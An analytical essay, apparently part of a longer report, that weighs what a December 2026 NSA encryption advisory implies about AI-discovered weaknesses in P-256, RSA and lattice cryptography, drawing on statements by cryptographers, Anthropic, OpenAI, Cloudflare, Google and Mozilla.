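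Even the separate part has an alternative explanation. The NSA already wanted to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers, and it could have decided that AI made any delay riskier without knowing of a particular break. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader called Soatok advised anyone worried about the newness of post-quantum methods to deploy hybrids, which combine old and new methods. Schneier thought the panicked statements were unwarranted, though he called the matter "real and important".

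Alfred Menezes, a professor emeritus at the University of Waterloo, also suspects P-256. Reuters named him and Valsorda among several cryptographers who had pointed to it, in a story that ran on AsiaOne as *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). His opinion deserves attention because he has experience interpreting NSA announcements. He and Koblitz examined theories based on the peculiar wording and timing of the agency's August 2015 announcement of its plans for post-quantum cryptography in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. But Reuters does not quote Menezes or give his argument, so readers cannot tell whether he noticed anything that Valsorda did not.

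If this view is right, the advisory concerns a type of key that is widely used on the web. Avesta Hojjati, chief technology officer of the security company Netwrix, told Reuters that slightly more than half of the hundreds of millions of web certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist retired from Columbia University, interpreted the advisory in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 3 December 2026). He said he was reading "tea leaves", and he called Valsorda's post the best close reading he had seen. His first conclusion was that the NSA no longer considers some elliptic curves strong enough, which suggested to him that an AI system had produced an algorithm "about good enough to threaten these curves". He was not surprised that larger curves were still acceptable, since cryptographers have long known that key length matters.

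Bellovin was more surprised that the NSA still accepted RSA. He took this as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring, which people have studied for about 350 years. He also raised the possibility that AI had proved factoring to be inherently hard, which he said would be a wonderful result, although it would not protect RSA from a quantum computer. But the advisory would read the same if AI had made some progress on factoring and 3072-bit keys still had enough security margin.

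Bellovin doubted that the warning should worry most people as much as it worries the NSA. The agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but Bellovin does not much mind who reads his Amazon purchase history by then.

Bellovin and Schneier both drew on Valsorda, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than three independent readings would be. None of the three reported having seen the finding. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who says his company received a briefing, named RSA as well. In a post of 2 December that Tsai reproduces, he wrote: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince was urging people to move to post-quantum standards, which would replace both methods whatever the AI companies found, so he may not have been describing what the discoveries affect. If he was, Valsorda and Bellovin are too optimistic about RSA. Shostack reports that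 Prince then walked back his strong statements and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Reuters asked the NSA, OpenAI and Anthropic whether elliptic curves in general or P-256 in particular were at risk, and none of them immediately replied.

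## The view that the advisory reflects standing policy and long lead times

Ryan Hurst read the advisory on the same day as Valsorda and agreed with him about what to do next, but thought the list of algorithms was much weaker evidence. The NSA's guidance from May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so Hurst would expect both in the December advisory "with or without a new attack".

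This is a good objection to much of what people inferred that week. If the NSA would have named P-384 either way, you can't infer from its appearance in the advisory whether anyone has found an attack on smaller curves. The same is true of any other line the NSA could have copied from an older document.

Hurst wrote that the joint statement "adds something new" because it confirms that AI companies disclosed findings about cryptography in use, and he allowed that Valsorda "may be right about the curves". But he argued that the public wording doesn't show whether he or Valsorda is right, and that nobody needs to know this to start migrating.

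### Reasons to hurry without a new attack

Hurst bets that the urgency "has a simple explanation": AI is getting better at mathematics and will probably turn up things nobody anticipated, and the federal government has a good idea of how long it takes to change its own systems.

His example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address directory so that a computer can check that the address it received for a site is genuine. In 2008 OMB gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt it. They had guidance, a pilot project to learn from, and a deadline for submitting their plans. Almost seventeen years after the due date, NIST's scans still find federal domains without signatures. Outside scans can't show whether agencies check the signatures inside their own networks, so the actual situation may be worse.

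Agencies' slow adoption of DNSSEC is a good reason for the NSA to start pushing them early. It explains less well why the NSA did so on 2 December, since agencies were presumably just as slow the year before.

Hurst's other example, about purchasing, fits the documents more closely. Someone writing a hardware contract can ask the vendor how to change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its firmware. If that requires replacing the board, the buyer needs to know while they can still choose another product. The buyer can cite a public advisory when the procurement office asks why the requirement is there, and the advisory reaches all the vendors at once. Hurst thinks these benefits alone would be a good reason for a press release, and he interprets the NSA's message as a reminder to do work that people already knew was needed.

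The agency's older documents support him on the timescales. In its 2016 FAQ, the NSA said algorithms often take 20 years to deploy fully on National Security Systems, equipment often stays in use for 30 years or more, and the information often keeps its intelligence value for 30 years. At that pace, the algorithms the NSA chose in 2022 would not be fully deployed until 2042, seven years after the government's target.

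The urgency about firmware is not new either. In its 2024 FAQ, the NSA called firmware signatures "more urgent" than other uses. It wanted vendors to start with LMS and XMSS, which were available in approved products, rather than wait for ML-DSA. It expected some long-lived signatures to switch in 2025. The NSA's December 2026 warning that a device's signature checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase largely repeated this earlier guidance.

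The 1 January deadline for new purchases also gave the agency a reason to issue the advisory in December, and Otto presented it as coming ahead of that deadline. According to Stern's March slides, an interagency policy deprecated CNSA 1.0 in 2025 and the transition "ramps up" in 2026. A strongly worded reminder a month before the deadline would not have surprised people in the field.

There is also a precedent from August 2015, when the NSA abruptly announced that it was planning for post-quantum cryptography and outsiders wondered what it had learned. The NSA later explained that a rule requiring elliptic curves in new commercial purchases would have taken effect that October, which made it "an opportune time" to tell people about the change. The agency also addressed whether the announcement meant that a quantum computer existed. It said it did not know if or when a large enough one would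 exist, but that it had to write requirements for systems that would run for decades.

That explanation is believable, though Koblitz and Menezes found the episode puzzling enough to examine rival theories. The 2015 episode is also only partly comparable to 2026, because outsiders in 2015 could only speculate about a secret discovery, while the NSA itself said in 2026 that companies had reported discoveries.

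### The calls for calm

Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, made a similar argument on LinkedIn. According to Soghoian's 4 December summary of the post, Joyce said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the migration was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

In that summary, Joyce doesn't deny that AI companies found something, but he doesn't name an algorithm, estimate the resources an attack would need or claim to have seen the finding. Soghoian lists him with Prince, Valsorda and Schneier among people whose comments "may or may not be based on non-public information".

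Joyce is well placed to judge how the NSA communicates. According to a biography in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Convening to Act*, he spent more than 34 years at the agency and for a time ran Tailored Access Operations, its hacking unit for gathering foreign intelligence. The biography also lists board and advisory roles for companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, which turned out to be one of the two companies behind the discoveries. If Joyce was still advising OpenAI in December, he may have known more than he wrote, or he may have had a reason to avoid causing alarm, but neither the biography nor Soghoian's summary shows that anyone briefed him.

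His comment is about how fast to react and is compatible with Valsorda's view of the curves. If breaking a single P-256 key cost hundreds of millions of dollars, replacing P-256 would be a strategic priority, but hardly anyone would face a tactical emergency.

In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Adam Segal (2026), who directs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to the public reaction. He pointed out that Elon Musk had announced that "older protocols are no longer secure", which the agencies had not said, and that bitcoin fell. Segal described the warning as a call to do something that people "have known about for a while but are underprepared for". He accepted, however, that AI models were producing mathematics that threatened systems in use, and that there might be less time to replace those systems than people had expected.

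Other experts gave much the same advice. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), a 3 December report for Cybersecurity Dive, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly. Geller's opening sentence was more alarming, saying that, according to the government, AI models were "getting closer to cracking" the encryption behind modern life. Experts in *'Don't panic'* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story from the same day, also told firms to speed up their upgrades without panicking.

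These experts spoke two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses. The confirmation doesn't necessarily contradict them, since a weakened method can't always be cracked.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an Axios report from 5 December, cites an unnamed US official who said that "Bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food. The report also describes the earlier warnings as a chaotic rollout that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat's severity. An anonymous reassurance about bank accounts is weak evidence about the mathematics, although it agrees with everything officials have said on the record.

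### Dalton's puzzle

In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2 December 2026), Mark Dalton described a "strange tension" between the headline, in which the NSA calls for an immediate transition, and the list of tasks, which would take months or years. Neither reading explains this neatly. An operator can change some settings at once, but the six steps also include setting up new certificate authorities, reissuing certificates, signing software again and updating firmware. Some of these have to happen in order, because a new certificate authority must be set up before it can issue certificates.

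Dalton found it just as odd that the list begins with an inventory. An agency that had not started one by December 2026 had already ignored the June executive order and OMB's instructions. He found it even stranger that the warning came from the NSA, which he called a serious organization not known for hyperbole.

His solution is to read "immediate" as an instruction to begin. He says organizations should find the money, get their leaders' attention, talk to vendors and start the inventory now. If they tried to finish immediately, he expects they would cause outages by installing algorithms on equipment that can't handle them, and would have trouble buying what they need. By September, he writes, only 16 post-quantum implementations had certification under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for testing cryptographic modules.

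Dalton adds that the remedy is the same however urgent the AI companies' disclosure makes it. This supports Hurst's case, because the NSA could then have recommended these steps whatever the companies had found. But Dalton only partly answers his own question about tone. He calls the NSA's urgency "slightly alarmist" without explaining why an agency that avoids hyperbole would choose such a headline.

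One answer is that lead times and a new attack both mattered. Suppose the NSA learned of an attack that was impractical today but might become practical in ten years. A government that needs 20 years to replace an algorithm would have to treat that as urgent, but all it could tell operators to do immediately would be to start a long list of slow tasks. Hurst's account of government delay would then explain why the NSA issued a press release about a distant attack.

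### What the old rules do not predict

A line in the December documents is useful evidence about the discoveries only if the NSA's earlier guidance gave no reason to expect it. The table compares these documents with the NSA's 2016 FAQ and its later practice.

| In the December 2026 documents | Earlier NSA position | Would the earlier position predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| P-384 or 3072-bit RSA for certificate roots | Both on CNSA 1.0 | Yes |
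| 2048-bit RSA for some legacy uses | An exception for certificate systems since 2015 | Yes |
| P-256 flagged, by elimination | Dropped in 2015 | Yes |
| Deprecated Diffie-Hellman groups flagged | 2048-bit Diffie-Hellman dropped in 2015 | Yes |
| No flag on RSA keys below 3072 bits | RSA-2048 dropped in 2015, except in certificate systems | No |
| No flag on P-521 | Special approval needed | No |
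| Instructions for hybrid key exchange | Hybrids discouraged | No |
| AI discoveries given as a reason | Quantum computers the only stated reason | No |

Garrett accepts that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving Ed25519 off an approved list doesn't imply that it is insecure. But he pointed out an oddity that this practice can't explain. The NSA flags small curves in its examples but not short RSA keys, which it hasn't approved either.

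The 2016 FAQ makes this look odder, because the NSA ruled out P-256, 2048-bit RSA and 2048-bit Diffie-Hellman together in one short list. In December 2026 it flagged small curves and old Diffie-Hellman groups again, but not RSA. If the NSA copied the old list, it must have either removed RSA deliberately or forgotten it.

The best innocent explanation is the 2015 exception for certificate systems. The NSA attached its new footnote about legacy support to an instruction about certificate roots, so the footnote is almost exactly what one would expect from the old rule. The NSA may not have wanted operators to fill their inventories with certificates it already tolerated. The exception doesn't explain the whole omission, because the inventory also covers key agreement and the exception never did. An operator who still used 2048-bit RSA to agree keys would have been outside the rules for eleven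 years, and the NSA doesn't mention that case in its examples. It introduced those examples with "e.g.", though, so it may have left the case out only to keep the list short.

Garrett's own innocent explanation was that only RSA-2048 needs an exception for old software. His TPM example complicates this, because most older chips can't use P-384 either, and they sign much faster with P-256 than with RSA-2048. An agency making allowances for such hardware would have had a practical reason to tolerate P-256. The comparison is imperfect, because TPMs hold keys for individual devices and the NSA's footnote is about roots.

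P-521 is a smaller clue. Anyone checking only for compliance with the 2016 rules would have flagged both P-521 and P-256, but the agency may have relaxed its rule on P-521 in the decade between the two documents. The change on hybrids is a sign of haste but gives little indication of which method is weak.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much Garrett's observation could matter. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that P-256 is among the affected methods. The reader thinks the NSA would leave short RSA keys out of its examples half the time if P-256 were weak and RSA were not, and a fifth of the time otherwise. The omission should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 71%. Someone who thinks the 2015 exception completely explains the omission would stay at 50%. The mention of P-384 should not change anyone's estimate, because the NSA was almost certain to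 include it in either case.

Garrett also had evidence from outside the advisory. He reports that Google Chrome will stop trusting intermediate certificate authorities that use P-256 while continuing to trust those that use RSA-2048. The NSA's old exceptions don't bind Google, so they can't explain that choice. Garrett infers that somebody has reason to think P-256 is now the weaker of the two. Because Chrome still accepts P-256 certificates for individual sites but not RSA-1024 ones, he suggests, with a "maybe", that P-256 is still stronger than RSA-1024. If Google's engineers had only read the same documents as Valsorda, though, their decision would just be another interpretation of the advisory.

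The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that only standing policy was involved. In October, with the same January deadline approaching, the NSA cited only quantum computing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed that the discoveries it cited in December were real weaknesses. Hurst's guess that AI's general progress was enough to explain the urgency was reasonable on 2 December but now looks incomplete.

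His narrower objection still holds, because the companies did not say which methods were weak. The NSA could have received a report about one method and still have taken most of its examples from older guidance. The companies did write that everyone can address the problem "by taking the steps the NSA has laid out". Those steps include 3072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps, which the companies would be unlikely to endorse if they knew that either was close to being broken. But the main step is to adopt post-quantum methods, which would deal with a weakness in any of the older ones, so the endorsement doesn't show that P-256 in particular is weak.

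Garrett's observation therefore restores part of Valsorda's inference. It makes P-256 a better candidate than RSA, but doesn't show how much strength P-256 has lost. It supports the inference less strongly for Curve25519. Garrett argues that the NSA can't have listed EdDSA merely because it was unapproved, since RSA-2048 was unapproved too and the NSA left it out. But RSA-2048 has had an exception since 2015 and EdDSA has never had one, so the NSA had reason to treat them differently before any AI company reported a discovery.

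## Whether Anthropic's lattice papers prompted the advisory

In the first days after the advisory, some people thought the NSA was worried about the newer methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rather than older ones such as P-256 and RSA. They thought so because Anthropic had published four papers on the mathematics behind the newer methods on 30 November, two days before the advisory. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that the discoveries the government had cited were unrelated to those papers, and they are almost certainly right. Several people had already reached the same conclusion, although some of their reasons were weaker than they seemed.

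### How the two became one story

The rumors came before the papers and the advisory. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) recounts that on Saturday 28 November the Guardian reported that frontier AI labs had undisclosed cryptographic findings that could upend the security of the whole internet. The next day a panel of cryptographers announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which would assess advances of this kind. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Anthropic published its papers on attacking encryption late on Monday 30 November. People had spent the weekend hearing that an AI lab could break encryption, so it was natural to assume that the rumors had been about these papers.

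The NSA's wording on the Wednesday did little to distinguish the findings behind its advisory from Anthropic's papers. It wrote that companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" discoveries. This could have been describing Anthropic, a frontier AI company that gave the US government drafts of its papers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. Lattice methods also fit the NSA's description of the affected systems as "currently in use". *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, says most web servers and browsers support the lattice method ML-KEM, and that it often appears in messaging designs like those of Signal and iMessage.

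Journalists reported the advisory alongside Anthropic's papers. In his CyberScoop report, Otto wrote that the NSA's push came "following disclosures from Anthropic" that weakened the math behind the two standards. The order of events was correct, but many readers would have taken this to mean that the disclosures caused the push. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026), published in Fortune that evening, made the same connection in its headline. In the text, however, Shao presented the advisory as the latest in a series of developments and warned of "confusion and mixed messages". CNBC also reported the papers and the advisory together and used the word "crack" for Anthropic's method, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), a community news site's summary of the week.

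Matishak and Martin were more careful and wrote on 2 December that it was "not clear" whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. By 6 December CyberScoop was treating that research and the findings behind the advisory as separate, and Johnson described a confusing disclosure process around two different findings.

### What Anthropic published

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which have a regular algebraic pattern that makes them efficient. Unstructured lattices are slower to use because they lack this pattern, but they may give an attacker less to exploit. The paper that attracted most of the attention describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Anthropic produced the research with unreleased Claude models, as part of testing what they can do.

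The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how fast the computation needed for an attack grows as the problem gets larger. An algorithm can be the fastest on very large problems and still be impractical at the sizes people use, as Anthropic's is. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at those sizes the algorithm would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The assessment says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the two standards. Encryption methods in current use are usually expected to take at least about 2¹²⁸ steps to break.

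No existing machine could start such a computation. Cloudflare estimated on 1 December that the algorithm would need at least billions of error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, while today's machines have only thousands of qubits of any kind. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell cryptographer and CIRG member, told Shao that running it would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe".

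Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that its results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". According to Otto, the company still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

Nobody could run Anthropic's attack, but it can still reduce confidence in structured lattices because it suggests that their extra structure helps the attacker, at least when the lattices are enormous and the attacker has a quantum computer. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks on lattice methods essentially ignore this structure and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard to break as any others. Stephens-Davidowitz said the papers contained "algorithmic ideas that we were not aware of", and that cryptographers had only started to understand them.

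Anthropic said it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Otto reports that the other three papers strengthened confidence in unstructured systems, which are slower than structured ones.

### The review group's assessment

CIRG says it advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected and planning for resilience. It lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. They serve in a personal capacity, so the group's statements don't commit their employers.

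CIRG did not exist when Anthropic sent out its drafts. Shao reports that several of the researchers who received them on 16 November joined it later. They had two weeks to read the work before CIRG published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as the papers. The assessment, which CIRG called "initial", is therefore a quick opinion from well-qualified people.

Some CIRG members might be inclined to defend their own work. Lyubashevsky co-led the team behind two algorithms that NIST adopted as standards, and the members whom Shao interviewed include people who developed the mathematical foundations of the current standards. But the group also includes people who develop attacks, and its assessment was less reassuring than Anthropic's in one respect. According to Otto, Anthropic tested its method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG thought it reasonable to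 expect improvements "in the near future" and left open whether they would make the standards themselves easier to break.

That uncertainty comes from how the standards are scaled up. CIRG explains that their security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than people had believed if someone enlarged each structured component. The larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead use more components of the same size, so an improved attack might work only on systems that nobody has built, or it might carry over to the real ones. Lyubashevsky told Shao that the gap was too large for anyone to name a single breakthrough that would close it.

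CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised people adopting the standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and urged NIST to standardize more alternatives even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one backup, HQC, which has a different mathematical basis.

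On 1 December, a day before the NSA told operators to speed up, Ryan advised organizations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now. He considered a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys a greater danger than the new algorithm. He thought NIST should reassess the standards' strength but expected this to take weeks or months.

### The case for two separate discoveries

In a parenthetical remark, Valsorda called the lattice papers' result "completely theoretical" and said it should not have received so much attention. He saw no sign in the advisory of new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice standards the NSA wants people to adopt. Matishak and Martin also pointed out that the NSA had left those standards unchanged.

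The NSA could have known about the weakness in lattices and still urged people to move to them quickly. CIRG's members knew about it and recommended the move anyway, because the older methods are in more danger from quantum computers. The NSA's recommendation therefore shows only that it does not consider the lattice result serious. That makes the result a poor explanation for the advisory, since a minor weakness in the replacements gives nobody a reason to abandon RSA and elliptic curves sooner.

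The papers could have alarmed the NSA indirectly, as a sample of what AI might soon do to other methods. That would fit Hurst's idea that general progress in AI mathematics was enough to explain the urgency. It fits the press release badly, because the NSA described discoveries that already affect some systems, not a trend.

The advisory relaxed the NSA's old objection to hybrids two days after CIRG encouraged them. Valsorda's explanation, that the NSA was in a hurry, seems better than one based on the lattice papers. The change could fit those papers as a precaution against a better lattice attack, but the NSA would then presumably have recommended hybrids to everyone, not only to operators "needing" one.

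Valsorda also argued that the papers should increase confidence in the standards, since AI labs were evidently studying them "and this is the best they found". On 2 December, his argument could cover only the labs' published work. The NSA had just revealed that companies were also disclosing work to the government, and an outsider couldn't rule out that this work included a worse lattice attack. Anthropic and OpenAI resolved that uncertainty three days later.

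The NSA's use of the plural "companies" is weaker evidence that it meant something other than, or beyond, the lattice papers, which only Anthropic had written. CIRG mentions in a footnote that researchers had recently used a result by OpenAI in slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices, which CIRG says are separate from Anthropic's work. Two AI companies had therefore contributed to public research relevant to lattices by the time of the advisory, and an official summarizing all of it could have written "companies".

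The NSA placed the new threat "alongside" the existing quantum concerns. That wording is harder to reconcile with the lattice papers, because an attack that requires an enormous quantum computer would be one of those concerns.

Soghoian drew the distinction most clearly. He wrote on 4 December that people were confusing Anthropic's published research, which outside cryptographers did not consider a threat to cryptography in use, with findings that nobody had released. His argument depends on those findings being secret. The NSA's wording alone doesn't establish that, because a company can disclose something responsibly to the government and then publish it, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers. But other people's behavior on 2 December makes sense only if something was still secret.

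Matthew Prince's behavior is the best example. In the post that Tsai reproduces, Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been "briefed on something" and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Anyone could download the lattice papers by then, so if he had meant them, there would have been no details to hold back. The day before, Cloudflare had published an analysis that called Anthropic's research "purely theoretical", according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call*. Prince now told people not to underestimate the danger. He might have been exaggerating, and he later softened his advice, but he was hardly talking about a result his company had just dismissed. The British confirmation on 3 December of a "previously undisclosed" discovery supports the same conclusion and comes from an official source.

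Anthropic's earlier conduct also suggests that the undisclosed finding is of a different kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic 2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack that an Anthropic researcher developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview against HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list when it published the paper, and the designers withdrew HAWK (Wetmore 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). HAWK was not protecting any production system and nobody can run the lattice attack, so Anthropic could publish both attacks without putting anyone's data at risk. It evidently did not think it could safely publish whatever it reported privately to the government.

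NIST's declaration of confidence is less useful here because, as Soghoian noticed, it does not seem to cover the private disclosures. The statement begins with "Recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", which may have strengthened the impression that the two were connected. NIST's plans are more informative, since Soghoian reports that it is reassessing the older, quantum-vulnerable standards and will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring them. Its concern is therefore with the methods that lattices are meant to replace.

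These clues were already better explained by separate discoveries before the companies issued their statement on 5 December. That statement allows a direct comparison of the two.

| | The lattice papers | The undisclosed finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When the US government learned of it | 16 November 2026 | "Promptly" after discovery; the companies withhold the dates |
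| What it affects | The long-term case for structured lattices, including those in ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Yes, an enormous one | Not stated |
| Published | Yes, on 30 November | No |
| Outside assessment | CIRG, 30 November | None published |

The third row leaves little doubt. A discovery about the mathematics behind ML-KEM must affect ML-KEM, unless the companies were using "affect" only in a practical sense. They also said that the standards do not share the weaknesses, which rules out that reading.

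This is still the companies' account, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its published research not being seen as the cause of a national alarm. But Anthropic knows what it reported, and OpenAI, a competitor, signed the same text. The companies also wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Officials could easily have contradicted them if they had misrepresented what the NSA meant, and as of 6 December none had done so publicly.

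### What the companies' statement leaves open

No US agency has explicitly said that the advisory was unrelated to the lattice papers. The relevant part of the NSA's press release mentions neither Anthropic nor lattice research. Matishak and Martin were accurate when they called the connection unclear on 2 December. Hurst's caution about elliptic curves also applied to lattices, because the public wording alone couldn't rule out a lattice discovery. Without the companies' statement, a reader would have had good reasons to think the advisory and the papers were unrelated, but no confirmation.

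The companies identified the discoveries the government was referring to, but that does not explain why the NSA chose that week. The lattice papers might have affected the timing even though they were not the threat. Officials had watched rumors spread since the weekend and may have wanted to say something before more people concluded that the replacements were broken. Nobody has said on the record that this happened.

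The address of the advisory PDF that Tsai links to contains the date 1 December, which suggests that the NSA had uploaded the file by the day after Anthropic published the papers. Agencies seldom write and approve technical guidance in a day, so if the lattice research influenced the advisory at all, it was probably through the drafts that the government had received on 16 November rather than through the public reaction to the papers.

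## The evidence on each disputed point

The companies' statement of 5 December established that the weaknesses are real and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. People still disagreed about whether P-256 was affected, whether RSA was, and how close anyone was to a usable attack. The advisory's wording can do little more to resolve these disputes, so the useful evidence is what people said and did in the days around its release.

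These sources had very different access to the facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies know what the discoveries are but have not named any algorithm. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare says his company received a briefing, but his posts are hard to interpret. Mozilla says it has no inside information, and Google hasn't said what it knows. The two most specific claims, that P-256 is broken and that RSA-2048 is not, come from unnamed people and reached the public second-hand.

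### P-256

On the morning of 3 December, Schneier predicted that "Something's going to drop," based only on the inventory item and Valsorda's analysis of it. Martin (2026) reported for The Record, in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, that by the next day Schneier had added that "a reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier warned that he meant "broken" in the cryptographers' sense and said, "I don't know the details (and they matter)." The Record's parent, Recorded Future News, had not confirmed his account.

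The weight of this tip depends on who the source is. It would nearly settle the question if it came from an official or a company researcher who had seen the finding, but it would add very little if it came from a cryptographer who had heard the claim from a colleague or simply found Valsorda's post convincing. Schneier called the source reliable, which counts for something because he has a reputation to protect. But he already thought the advisory implied a break in elliptic curves, so he was hearing what he expected to hear.

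Adam Back, a cryptographer prominent in the bitcoin world, objected under Schneier's post that the NSA had stopped approving P-256 eleven years earlier, and he called the speculation about the new guidance "Chinese whispers". That is a fair description of how a guess can end up reported as news, because thousands of people read Valsorda's inference on 2 December and any of them could have repeated it to someone who then passed it on as fact. But the objection doesn't apply to a source who had actually seen the finding, and Back isn't neutral, since a weakness in P-256 would raise doubts about bitcoin's own 256-bit curve.

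Google's evidence is easier to examine because it is a public decision that will cost people money. On 3 December, the Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, which gave those authorities a little over three months' notice.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains that Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning if any authority above a site's certificate, including the root, has a P-256 key. The rule covers only publicly trusted authorities, not private ones that an organization has added to Chrome for its own use. For now, a site's own key can still be P-256. By Hurst's count, about one in four unexpired web certificates were issued under an affected authority. Nearly all of these will expire before the deadline,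 so most site owners should notice nothing, but the authorities have to issue the replacements from chains that use only P-384 or RSA.

Google did not say why it had singled out P-256. It linked to the NSA's advisory, mentioned "increased urgency" and recommended authorities that comply with CNSA 1.0. Martin suggests that Google may be following the NSA's guidance rather than acting on knowledge of a particular weakness, since CNSA 1.0 has never permitted P-256. Garrett's observation that Chrome will still trust authorities that use RSA-2048 counts against this, because RSA-2048 is also below the CNSA 1.0 minimum.

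Google's choice of replacements is also odd if it was worried only about quantum computers, because P-384 and RSA are little better than P-256 against them. Google had no old list of its own to repeat, as the NSA did. It also expects to support a real solution soon: Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format for post-quantum authentication, which it says certificate authorities should be able to offer "very early next year". If quantum computers were its only concern, Google could have waited for those certificates and spared everyone an extra change of keys.

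Two innocent explanations remain. Google may have simply copied the NSA, assuming it had a good reason for flagging small curves. Google may also have chosen the key type that was easiest to retire. By Hurst's count, three-quarters of web certificates have no P-256 key above them in the chain, and RSA is common among the authorities that issued those certificates, so a ban on RSA-2048 would probably have disrupted far more of the web.

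Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from certificates that use P-256 and replacing browser components that rely on algorithms derived from the curve, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne. It set no cutoff date and said it had no inside information about the AI discoveries. Its decision is therefore a well-informed reaction to public documents, and perhaps to Chrome, since certificate authorities will have to replace their P-256 keys for Google whatever Mozilla does. The decision adds almost nothing to what Valsorda had already inferred.

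Google's decision is stronger evidence because Google set a date, accepted that some sites would break, and treated P-256 more harshly than RSA-2048, even though RSA-2048 is weaker by the published estimates. Google might also know more than Mozilla. It develops frontier models, it signed the technology companies' statement on 2 December, and it did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, whereas Mozilla volunteered that it knew nothing. But nobody has said that Google received a briefing, and declining to comment is normal for a large company during a security scare.

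P-256 is the best-supported candidate, and the main evidence for it apart from the advisory itself is the Chrome rule. Nobody who claims to know the finding has named the curve on the record. The rule provides no evidence about Curve25519, because publicly trusted web certificates don't use it. In the same post, Google recommends a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, but that doesn't show that it trusts X25519 alone.

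### RSA

Most of the case that RSA is affected comes from Matthew Prince. According to Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, Prince told Fortune on 1 December, the day before the advisory, that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure and that the week's scare was only the start. The following night he posted on X that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reported for Gizmodo that Prince also told his followers to assume the new discoveries affect any system using RSA or elliptic curves.

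Asked on X whether RSA-2048 was broken, Prince replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the post, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The reply could be a yes, as many people would read it, but it could equally be an evasion or a hint that a different method was broken. A break in P-256 could reasonably count as worse because so many web connections and certificates depend on that curve.

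By 4 December, when Shostack described his retreat, Prince was pointing people to the NSA's guidelines. The guidelines still accept 3072-bit RSA, so Prince's advice no longer conflicted with the advisory.

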